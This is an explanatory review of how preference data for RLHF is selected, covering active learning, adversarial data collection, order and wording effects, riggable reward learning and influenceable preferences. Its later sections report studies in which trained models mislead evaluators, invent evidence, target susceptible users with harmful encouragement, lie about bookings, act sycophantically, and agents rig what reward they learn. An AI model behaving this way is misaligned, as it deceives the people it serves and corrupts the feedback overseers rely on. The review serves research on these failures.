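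Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, compared active selection with random selection using three older kinds of text classifier on four datasets. Active selection beat random selection in 60.9% of their main comparisons when the same model chose the data and learned from it, but in only 37.5% when one model chose the data and another learned from it. Most differences were a percentage point or two, but some were large. On customer reviews, one network reached 74.1% accuracy with random data and 65.2% with data that a committee of networks of another type had selected.

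The problem depends on the task. Lowell and colleagues also tested models that find the names of people, places and organisations in text, and for these models, transferred data consistently worked at least as well as random data.

Later results with pretrained language models are more reassuring. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) trained one model on data selected by another, using BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which have similar designs. The selected data was significantly better than random data in 40 of 72 transfers, significantly worse in 17 and about equal in 15. When the researchers left the first 500 labels out of the scoring, only five transfers were worse. When the same model selected the data and trained on it, the selected data was worse in two of 36 cases, even with the first 500 labels included.

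The selection rule mattered more than the pair of models. With entropy alone, 11 of 24 transfers were worse than random. With BADGE, which looks for items the model is uncertain about for different reasons, only two of 24 were. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the three models draw roughly the same boundary between categories but differ about which part of it is most uncertain at any moment. Entropy works on one part at a time, so its early choices suit one particular model, while BADGE samples along the whole boundary from the start.

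BERT and RoBERTa are far more alike than the classifiers in Lowell and colleagues' study, which may be why the data transferred better. Successive versions of one laboratory's language model are probably alike too. But a successor writes different responses, so preference data about its predecessor's typical mistakes might do little to improve it, even if the same prompts are difficult for both.

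The Melikidze experiments already involved a kind of transfer between models. A reward model built on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model selected the pairs, and the researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The gap-seeking rules succeeded, which shows that preference data selected with one model family can help train another. InfoMax's failure is harder to interpret, because some of the pairs it selected may have been useful only for training the Qwen-based reward model.

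### Data collected to defeat a model

Some developers go further and pay people to write examples that a model gets wrong, a practice that resembles red-teaming. This is an extreme form of selection, since people invent difficult cases instead of picking them from a pool.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a large randomised experiment in which workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote questions whose answers were in the text. Some earned a bonus whenever they fooled a particular model, while others wrote questions with no model involved. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

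Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, in one case by 6 to 10 percentage points, but they usually did worse on more ordinary questions. BERT trained on the standard questions did significantly better than BERT trained on the adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside datasets, and by more than 10 points on six of them.

The experiment also separated the effect of trying to fool the model from the effect of succeeding. On SQuAD, a well-known set of questions about Wikipedia, BERT gave exactly the right answer 56.4% of the time after training on standard questions. It did so 51.9% of the time after training on a random sample of questions from people trying to fool it, and 42.6% after training on only the questions that succeeded. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model, much as a strict selection rule would, worsened performance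 on ordinary questions.

Workers also asked fewer questions about dates, because BERT was apparently good at answering them. In two sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled the model. A model trained only on the second set has few examples of a common type of question to learn from.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that adversarial collection needs more time. Their workers wrote statements about ten passages, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its passage. Collection ran for 20 rounds, and in one version the researchers retrained the model after every round. On a test that experts had written without trying to fool a model, the model trained on standard data did better for the first four rounds, but by the end the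 one trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors.

This is probably because workers had to keep finding new weaknesses. In the last round, someone with no model to beat wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while someone facing the retrained model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, a claim that requires counting to check. The adversarial statements had a wider vocabulary and more complex grammar, and fewer of them could be labeled correctly from their wording alone. Each cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still found them better value in the long run. The advantage was smaller with a newer model, which reached 85.8% accuracy with adversarial data and 83.1% with standard data.

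The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues collected hundreds of examples for each of ten passages and tested on those same passages. On outside datasets, their adversarial data was no better than standard data. Kaushik and colleagues covered thousands of passages with a fixed model and tested mostly on unfamiliar material. Adversarial data therefore seems to help when collection continues long enough to cover the area where people will use the model. Developers collecting preferences can retrain as often as Wallace and colleagues did, but chatbot users ask about far more than ten subjects, so a labelling budget may run out well before the benefit appears.

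### The case for a skewed dataset

A representative sample contains very few examples of rare events. If self-harm came up as rarely as it did in OpenAI's sample of user prompts, a random set of 20,000 prompts would include only about eight on the subject. A reward model can't learn from eight examples how to judge all the ways of responding to someone in danger.

The right mix depends on how much harm each mistake does. In the example with 95% ordinary and 5% odd prompts, suppose a mistake on an odd prompt does 19 times as much harm as one on an ordinary prompt. Multiplying each group's share by the harm gives 0.95 × 1 and 0.05 × 19, which are equal. The half-and-half sample then gives each group the right weight, and reweighting it to 95 and 5 would undo that.

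This is a strong argument for sampling dangerous topics heavily, but it supports uncertainty-seeking only where uncertainty and danger coincide. An entropy rule will skip the cases where the reward model is confidently wrong, which are where it is most dangerous. A developer who knows which rare cases matter can set a quota for each, which makes the selection probabilities known, so they can be used to weight the data. Uncertainty is more useful for finding rare cases that nobody thought to list.

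### Random shares, diversity and test sets

Mixing in random comparisons is a simple way to limit the skew. If a share α of the labels comes from random selection, each type of comparison makes up at least α times its pool share in the dataset, so no importance weight can exceed 1/α. With 20% random labels, the largest possible weight is 5. The random labels make collection somewhat less efficient. If a selected label is as informative as two random ones, replacing a fifth of the selected labels with random ones lowers the label-saving factor from 2 to about 1.8.

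Random labels alone may not correct an early mistake. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, if the learner requests 900 labels from group C and 100 at random, about five of the random labels will come from the overlooked group B. The learner's current cut-off gets those five wrong, but the better cut-off gets about 450 of the labels in C wrong, so a learner that counts every label equally will keep the worse cut-off. It also needs to weight the labels, or to use a model flexible enough to learn both groups. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford combine weights with limits on their variance and prove that their method corrects the sampling bias.

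Diversity terms spread out the selected items, so the learner is less likely to repeat a query. BADGE's better record in transfers and BAL-PM's advantage over plain BALD on human preferences are evidence that this helps. Variety in the candidate pool also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues limited their pool to the 15 largest models, results fell substantially, but a pool of only the five largest and five smallest nearly matched the full pool of 30.

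But a diverse sample isn't necessarily representative. A rule that covers ordinary and odd prompts equally would select half of each, which is the same skew as in the first example. The measure of variety may also depend on the model. Jelenić and colleagues found that different models' selections differed more under a rule based only on variety in the model's own representation than under entropy or BADGE. Random selection avoids both problems, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* calls it a source of "cheap diversity".

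None of these measures replaces a random test set that the developer keeps out of training. About 1,000 labels would measure an error rate of 11.5% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is 5% of a budget of 20,000 labels, but all of a budget of 1,000. Lowell and colleagues point out that needing a random test set is awkward for active learning, which exists to avoid collecting many random labels. Without those labels, however, a developer can't tell whether the selection is working, and good early results don't guarantee good results later.

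A random test set is also poor at measuring rare failures. The alternative is to sample each group at a chosen rate and weight the results. For the reward model in the first example, these are the standard errors, in percentage points, from 1,000 test labels:

| Error rate being measured | Random test set | Half ordinary, half odd, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary prompts | 1.0 | 1.3 |
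| Odd prompts | 6.9 | 2.2 |

The second design is slightly less precise overall but about three times as precise on the odd prompts. It works only if the developer can sort prompts into groups beforehand and samples at random within each group. The test set also needs fresh responses and new labels as the language model changes, because a reward model that scores last year's responses accurately may still score current ones poorly.

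## Can a system steer what it learns by choosing its own questions?

A selection rule can skew a dataset without favouring any particular conclusion. A system that chooses its own questions might also push its conclusions in one direction, for example toward the belief that people like brief answers, whatever people actually like. If a system picks questions only to learn and predicts people's answers correctly, a short argument from probability shows that it can't steer its conclusions this way. Some systems are also rewarded according to what they come to believe, which can give them a reason to steer.

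### Why an accurate learner can't push its own beliefs

Suppose a system is unsure whether people prefer brief answers (hypothesis H) or detailed ones. It shows someone one of each and gets an answer, a. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(H | a) = P(a | H) × P(H) / P(a)

The system doesn't know the answer in advance, but it can average the possible new beliefs, weighting each by the chance of the answer that leads to it:

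Sum over a of P(a) × P(H | a) = sum over a of P(a | H) × P(H) = P(H)

The P(a) terms cancel, and the chances of all possible answers under H add up to 1. The expected belief after the answer therefore equals the belief the system started with, whichever question it asks. One question may move the belief much further than another, but the system can't expect any question to raise or lower it on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

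For example, suppose the system starts with a belief of 0.5 in H, and its model assigns people an 80% chance of choosing the brief answer if H is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A choice of "brief" then raises its belief to 0.8, and a choice of "detailed" lowers it to 0.2. Under its model, each choice has a probability of 0.5, so its expected belief after the choice is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

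This protection applies to the system's own expectations. If H is true, the system's belief in H will tend to rise, which is just learning. The argument also assumes that the question selector uses no information that the belief update leaves out. If the selector had data on which annotators liked brief answers, it could send them every question, and a reward model that treated them as typical would end up with the wrong belief.

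### When the system misjudges how people answer

Now suppose people are more likely to choose whichever answer they see first. With the brief answer first, they choose it 60% of the time instead of 50%. The system doesn't correct for this, so its belief still moves to 0.8 or 0.2, and its expected belief becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Showing the detailed answer first would make it 0.44, so whoever decides the order can shift the expected belief.

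More data makes the error worse. Suppose people are evenly split, so neither hypothesis is right, and the brief answer always comes first. Each "brief" response multiplies the odds on H by 4, and each "detailed" response divides them by 4. Ten responses that split 6 to 4 raise the odds on H to 16 to 1, which is a belief of 94%. A hundred responses that split 60 to 40 raise them to about a trillion to one.

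The order effect does not shift the system's expected belief if the system accounts for it. Suppose that putting the brief answer first raises its share from 80% to 90% if H is true, and from 20% to 30% if H is false. A system that uses these figures raises its belief in H to 0.75 after "brief" and lowers it to 0.125 after "detailed". Its expected belief is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125, which is 0.5 again.

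Uncertainty-seeking queries are especially exposed to this kind of error, because an order effect, like a bias toward longer answers, distorts near-ties most.

A rule that selects questions only for their information treats 0.56 and 0.44 the same, so this isn't manipulation. But if the labelling software always shows the newest model's response second, that order biases every answer in the same direction.

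### How much order and wording matter

People seem to show only small order effects when they compare chatbot responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The imbalance was proportionally larger among slight preferences (18.5% for the second, 14.8% for the first), as we would expect if order matters most for near-ties. When ties are excluded, the second response was preferred 53% of the time, which would move the expected belief in the example to 0.52. This may overstate the effect, because Wang and colleagues warn that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

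Where researchers randomised the positions, the effect almost disappeared. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) found that annotators favoured the same position after the two responses were swapped in about 20% of pairs, compared with about 24% expected from random choice. Both results are averages over all pairs and could hide a larger effect on near-ties.

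AI judges are more susceptible. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, chose the second response more than 60% of the time, so the effect in the worked example is realistic for some AI judges. *Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets such effects as a sign of indifference, since a language model choosing between options it values about equally may pick "A" each time. The effect becomes rarer in larger models.

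Wording can shift people's answers too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. They first taught everyone how the game awarded points, so that different answers would not reflect different goals. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly toward the path that collected more points, while asking about decisions had no significant effect.

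Each group had only nine people, so the experiment gives an unreliable estimate of the size of the effect. In a follow-up with ten people per group, one wording significantly shifted answers toward a criterion the researchers hadn't intended. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend choosing the wording deliberately, so that people answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes. That makes sense if the developer knows which criterion is right, but it also gives whoever writes the question some control over the reward function.

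People may have no settled preference before they are asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of psychology showing that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

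A similar result appears in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The 16.7% figure is based on only three pairs of prompts, and on separate ratings rather than direct comparisons, so it may not apply to preference data.

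Some inconsistency in people's answers is noise. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Noise favours neither hypothesis, but a system that doesn't allow for it will become less confident when it shouldn't. In the example, if the system starts at 0.7 and people answer by tossing a coin, its expected belief falls to 0.64.

Adding terms for order, wording or individual annotators to the Bradley–Terry model would restore the protection for effects the developer knows about. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but argue that they make it harder to tell a preference that depends on context from no preference at all. They also found that the errors were skewed in one direction. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated content about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the most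 inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in an annotator's state distort their labels. A selection rule could cause such changes during a shift, for instance by sending the annotator a run of distressing comparisons just before a question about when a model should refuse.

Some systems also tell people what to pay attention to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. For example, if someone shows it how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to the distance from people, the robot shows two movements and asks the person to focus on that distance. In simulations, focusing on the unclear features beat standard active learning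 by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The robot's explanations also helped in a user study.

Framing its questions can therefore help a system learn, but this method assumes that people follow the instruction. The robot's model gives no weight to any feature the robot didn't mention. If someone chooses a movement because it keeps the coffee away from the laptop, the robot will treat the choice as evidence about how close it should get to people.

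### The order of the comparisons

The order in which people judge pairs can also decide the result, even if every answer is sincere. Suppose three reviewers rank three replies by majority vote, one pair at a time. The first reviewer ranks them blunt, gentle, funny. The second ranks them gentle, funny, blunt, and the third ranks them funny, blunt, gentle. Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority prefers blunt to gentle, gentle to funny, and funny to blunt.

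| First vote | Second vote | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle beats funny | Blunt beats gentle | Blunt, gentle, funny |
| Funny beats blunt | Gentle beats funny | Gentle, funny, blunt |
| Blunt beats gentle | Funny beats blunt | Funny, blunt, gentle |

Because the ranking has to be consistent, the first two votes determine the order of the remaining pair, and nobody votes on it. The person who sets the agenda can therefore make any of the three replies win.

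Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, prove that a chair who chooses the order of pairwise votes can influence the final ranking without knowing how anyone will vote. The chair starts with a vote between their two least favourite options, puts the winner against their third least favourite, and continues up to their favourite. The last winner takes first place, and the chair repeats the procedure for the remaining places. However people vote, no other agenda would have produced a ranking clearly closer to what the chair wanted.

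The proof assumes that earlier votes don't affect later ones. It also applies when an adviser asks a single leader with inconsistent judgements to compare options in a well-chosen order.

A Bradley–Terry reward model imposes the same consistency because it gives each response a single score. If it learns to score blunt 1 point above gentle and gentle 1 point above funny, it predicts an 88% chance that people prefer blunt to funny. An entropy rule will tend to skip that pair because the prediction looks confident, although it is the only comparison that would reveal the cycle. Random selection would eventually include it, and the model would learn that the three responses are about equally good.

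An entropy rule doesn't choose pairs to make a particular reply win, so the winner would depend on which pairs happened to come up first. The order affects the ranking only when the majority's judgements contain a cycle, and the proof doesn't show how common cycles are in judgements of chatbot responses.

### Systems that gain from what they learn

A system's incentives change if it earns reward under the reward function it ends up learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that acts, observes the results and uses this history to work out which reward function is correct. The average reward function it can expect to learn by following a policy π, its rule for choosing actions, is:

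Sum over histories h of P(h | π) × sum over reward functions R of P(R | h) × R

If this average depends on π, the agent is in a riggable learning process, because it can change what it learns, on average, by acting differently. The safer kind of process is uninfluenceable. There, facts about the world determine the reward function, or at least fix its probabilities, and the history only provides evidence about those facts:

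P(R | h) = sum over possible worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's actions can reveal which world it is in but can't change what is correct in that world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, for the same reason that an accurate learner can't choose which way its beliefs will move on average. A partial converse is that for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward functions, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough.

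An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game, and the agent normally earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent switches, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

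Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the kinds of process with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer as final. If both parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, but the choice of parent can still change the result. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child effectively chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

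Now suppose that banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, and that asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions.

| | Value under the banker reward | Value under the doctor reward | Reward function learned | Reward the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the agent asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent in an unriggable process never makes this kind of choice. A riggable process may not lead to such a choice, but there is always a way to relabel its reward functions so that it does.

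In a small simulated world where each step reduces the reward by 0.1, rigging also led to pointless questions. An agent that knew the mother would say "banker" still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. Without an answer, it weighted the two reward functions equally and calculated its reward as 4.9, although its reward under the doctor function was −0.1.

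A language model could have a similar incentive if it chose its own annotators. Suppose flattery is easier to write than accurate advice, and one group of annotators rates flattery highly. If the model's reward depended on what it learned from the annotators it chose, it would gain by sending its questions to that group.

Ordinary RLHF creates less of this incentive. The current reward model scores the language model's responses, and training doesn't normally reward a response for changing a later reward model. This is true even of the system that Asghari and colleagues update every 64 comparisons. The risk would be greater if developers trained one agent across many rounds and let it choose the questions. A model can also gain by misleading an annotator about a single response, even without any control over the questions.

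### When questions change what people want

A learning process can be uninfluenceable only if there is a fact about what people want that the system can't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the person's reward function change in response to what the system does.

Accurate prediction doesn't protect against steering when a question can change what someone wants. Suppose a system asks a question containing an argument that raises the chance someone really wants brief answers from 50% to 60%. A perfectly accurate system will update its estimate of what that person will want to 60%, which is correct partly because the system asked the question.

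Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He objects strongly at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also makes him a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him.

Judging everything by Bob's initial wishes avoids this if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. If he starts out believing them, the system will keep him a believer, even if he would otherwise change his mind. Planning only one step ahead also fails in some cases. For example, a recommender that plans this way may choose clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the user's trust later.

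Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system. Each goal either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option. They liken standard RLHF to judging the system by the person's final preferences, because annotators choose after reading the responses. That goal rewards converting Bob even if the system acts only once.

These cases and their numbers are invented, so they show that an incentive can exist, but not that real systems act on it. Some influence is also welcome. An annotator who changes their mind after reading a clear explanation may have learned something, and the mathematics alone is not enough to tell this apart from manipulation.

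### Remedies and their assumptions

Developers can remove much of the incentive to rig by separating the component that picks questions (the selector) from the language model in training, and rewarding the selector only for information. This assumes that the language model can't affect the questions in other ways, but it usually can, because it writes the responses. If it stops writing detailed answers, no question can include them. A pool of responses written by other models, like the one in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, provides more separation, while *ActiveDPO* provides none because the model in training also selects the comparisons. Separation also doesn't correct for order effects that the system misjudges, since those shift its beliefs even when the selector has no incentive to rig.

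Randomising the order is a simple way to correct for those effects, but only on average. If people choose the first answer 60% of the time, the brief answer wins 60% of the time when it is first and 40% when it is second. That averages 50%, so the expected belief returns to 0.5. This assumes that the effect is equally strong in both directions and that the system doesn't control the randomisation. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an AI evaluator whose scores depended more on position than on content, even though it was trained on pairs in random order. Its accuracy fell to 19.2% when the researchers swapped the replies in a test that had always put the preferred one first. Averaging the scores from both orders removes the position effect from each pair, but doubles the number of judgements. Neither method corrects for wording or for the sequence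 of comparisons.

A fixed share of random questions weakens the push only slightly. If a fifth of the questions are random and shown in random order, the average push in the example falls from 0.06 to 0.048. The random share is more useful as a check. Developers can train a second reward model on it alone and investigate any consistent disagreement between the two models. To rely on this check, they have to assume that the system can't change which questions count as random and that the wording doesn't distort both sets of answers in the same way.

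The most thorough remedy is to define the reward so that the agent's actions can't change it. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

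In the simulated world, the correct career was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When she was certain to say "banker", the agent collected the money without asking and earned 9.9. When the parents' answers were independent coin tosses, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. By the mother's standard, it earned an average of 2.45, while the agent with the fixed definition earned 5.0.

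This remedy assumes that developers can specify the right standard in advance, such as that the mother's answer is the one that counts, and that the agent can work out what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so complete protection against rigging would make it harder for developers to correct their own mistakes.

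A fixed reward also doesn't prevent influence if people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that pursues this initial wish makes him a poet, and he then hates that life.

In preference collection, the nearest equivalent is to fix the comparisons, their wording and order, and the annotators before training begins. This prevents the system from influencing its questions, but also from adapting them to what it has learned, which is how active learning is supposed to reduce the number of labels needed. A developer could instead fix only a small test set this way and let the selection rule choose the training comparisons.

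## What evidence is there that models influence the people who give feedback?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short account of the system that Christiano and colleagues built, describes how people teaching a robot to grasp objects ended up rewarding it for only appearing to grasp them. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

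That system controlled the robot and also chose which pairs of clips people compared, picking those on which its reward models disagreed most. But the selection rule was not rewarded for getting people to prefer the fake grasp. The camera angle hid the gap between hand and object, and would have done so in randomly chosen clips too. The rule could still have made the mistake last longer, because it would stop selecting clips of the fake grasp once the reward models agreed that it was good.

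### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in language models. They drew the questions at random, so the models chose only the answers.

In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. People judged the model's output from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. The training reward approximated human approval with either a reward model or, for programs, whether they passed the two simplest tests.

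| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being lazy. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests. On the passages, the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence.

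Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran part of the experiment and found serious flaws in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model was given so little of the passage that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer. A model trained this way can earn more reward by arguing better but not by being right.

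Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text. They re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and that a tight limit on solution length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

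The table is still good evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these models, but weak evidence that a well-built RLHF system would have the same effect. The flaws also suggest a risk for uncertainty-seeking queries, though neither team tested it. A selection rule that fills the queue with comparisons annotators can't check would reward the language model for sounding right, as the cut passages did.

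### Targeting susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models again chose only their replies. The users brought the topics, which included personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at first gave mostly harmless replies. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if those users rewarded support for the idea, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

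Most real users wouldn't reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mix of users who did and didn't. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation. It gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all. For example, it asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in this weather. This is close to a model using a question to steer its feedback, although the model didn't choose which conversations received ratings.

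Language models played all the users, so the experiment shows what training can produce when some people give feedback this way, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues also expect paid annotators to be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its response and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Matching comparisons to annotators could weaken this protection, because the topic would reveal who is judging if, for example, every physics question went to the same three people.

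### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a Llama model with eight billion parameters as an assistant in a simulated shop. The user wanted a product with a certain feature. The model had information about the cheapest option and chose only what to tell the user. After training for immediate user satisfaction, it claimed much more often that the product had the feature. When the model had no information about the feature, these claims rose from 20.9% of cases to 84.5%. When its information showed that the feature was missing, they rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

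The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it hadn't become much more confused about the facts, but that its claims no longer followed them closely. The model is small by current standards, and the experiment measured what it told users but didn't test whether people's feedback changed.

Released products also provide evidence. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering. In that case, users asked the questions and the models controlled only the answers. Chandna and colleagues criticize the 2024 experiment but accept that production systems have learned to mislead people. They attribute this to training on user feedback, which they distinguish from annotator feedback.

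*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies models that agree with users even when the users are wrong. It proves that training harder against a fixed reward increases this sycophancy if sycophantic responses are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring responses, and it traces the problem back to the preference data. Sycophancy can increase this way even if the model doesn't choose any of the comparisons.

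The effect is hard to measure. Researchers often count how frequently a model changes its answer after a user disagrees, but a model might do this because the user's claim strongly influences it or because it wasn't confident in its first answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that training after the initial stage mostly changes the model's confidence. A rise in changed answers is therefore poor evidence that RLHF taught the model to please people.

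### When someone else frames the question

People's answers also depend on what they see next to a comparison. In an experiment with 124 participants, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some people the points each path in a delivery game had earned, and others how far each path fell short of the best possible decisions. A control group saw no numbers. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but the two groups that saw them gave answers that followed the measure they saw more closely than the control group's answers did. The researchers designed the screens, so no model chose the questions or the answers.

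People can also fail to notice when a record of their choice is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare AI responses and then explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person praised the rejected response for being "specific and accurate". This shows that asking people to confirm or explain a choice is a weak check on what they preferred. It isn't evidence of a model influencing anyone, because the experimenter made the swaps.

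AI judges have a similar weakness. Wu told fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six did so in 4% to 33% of cases. When explicitly pressured to change its mind, the typical model did so 91% of the time. Models were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak, so an AI judge may be easiest to influence on near-ties.

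These results matter for a proposal by Asghari and colleagues. They expect responses to become too complex for people to compare unaided, and suggest having the AI frame the comparison to get more informative feedback. For example, a person could check an AI-written explanation of why one response is better. They leave testing this to future work.

At present, the selection rule decides which two responses annotators see, but annotators form their own view of them. If they checked an AI's explanation instead, the AI would have already chosen one of the responses. Suppose unaided people pick the better response in 70% of hard comparisons, while the AI picks it in 80% and writes an argument for its choice. Suppose also that people accept the argument 90% of the time when the AI is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong.

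| | AI is right (80% of comparisons) | AI is wrong (20%) | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts from unaided people | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct verdicts from people checking the AI's argument | 90% | 60% | 84% |

The labels are better overall, but they get worse where the AI is wrong and most needs correcting. An uncertainty-seeking rule would also select more of those cases. If the AI were wrong about half of the selected comparisons, accuracy with its arguments would be 75%, so most of the benefit would disappear. Asghari and colleagues mention debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, as one possible format. Debate would at least show people the case against each response.

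*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a language model building its own queries. The experiment trained two language models to write comparisons that would expose errors in an ensemble of five preference models. One model writes a response, and the other reads it and writes an alternative meant to make the ensemble disagree as much as possible. The prompts come from a dataset, so the models control both responses but not the topic.

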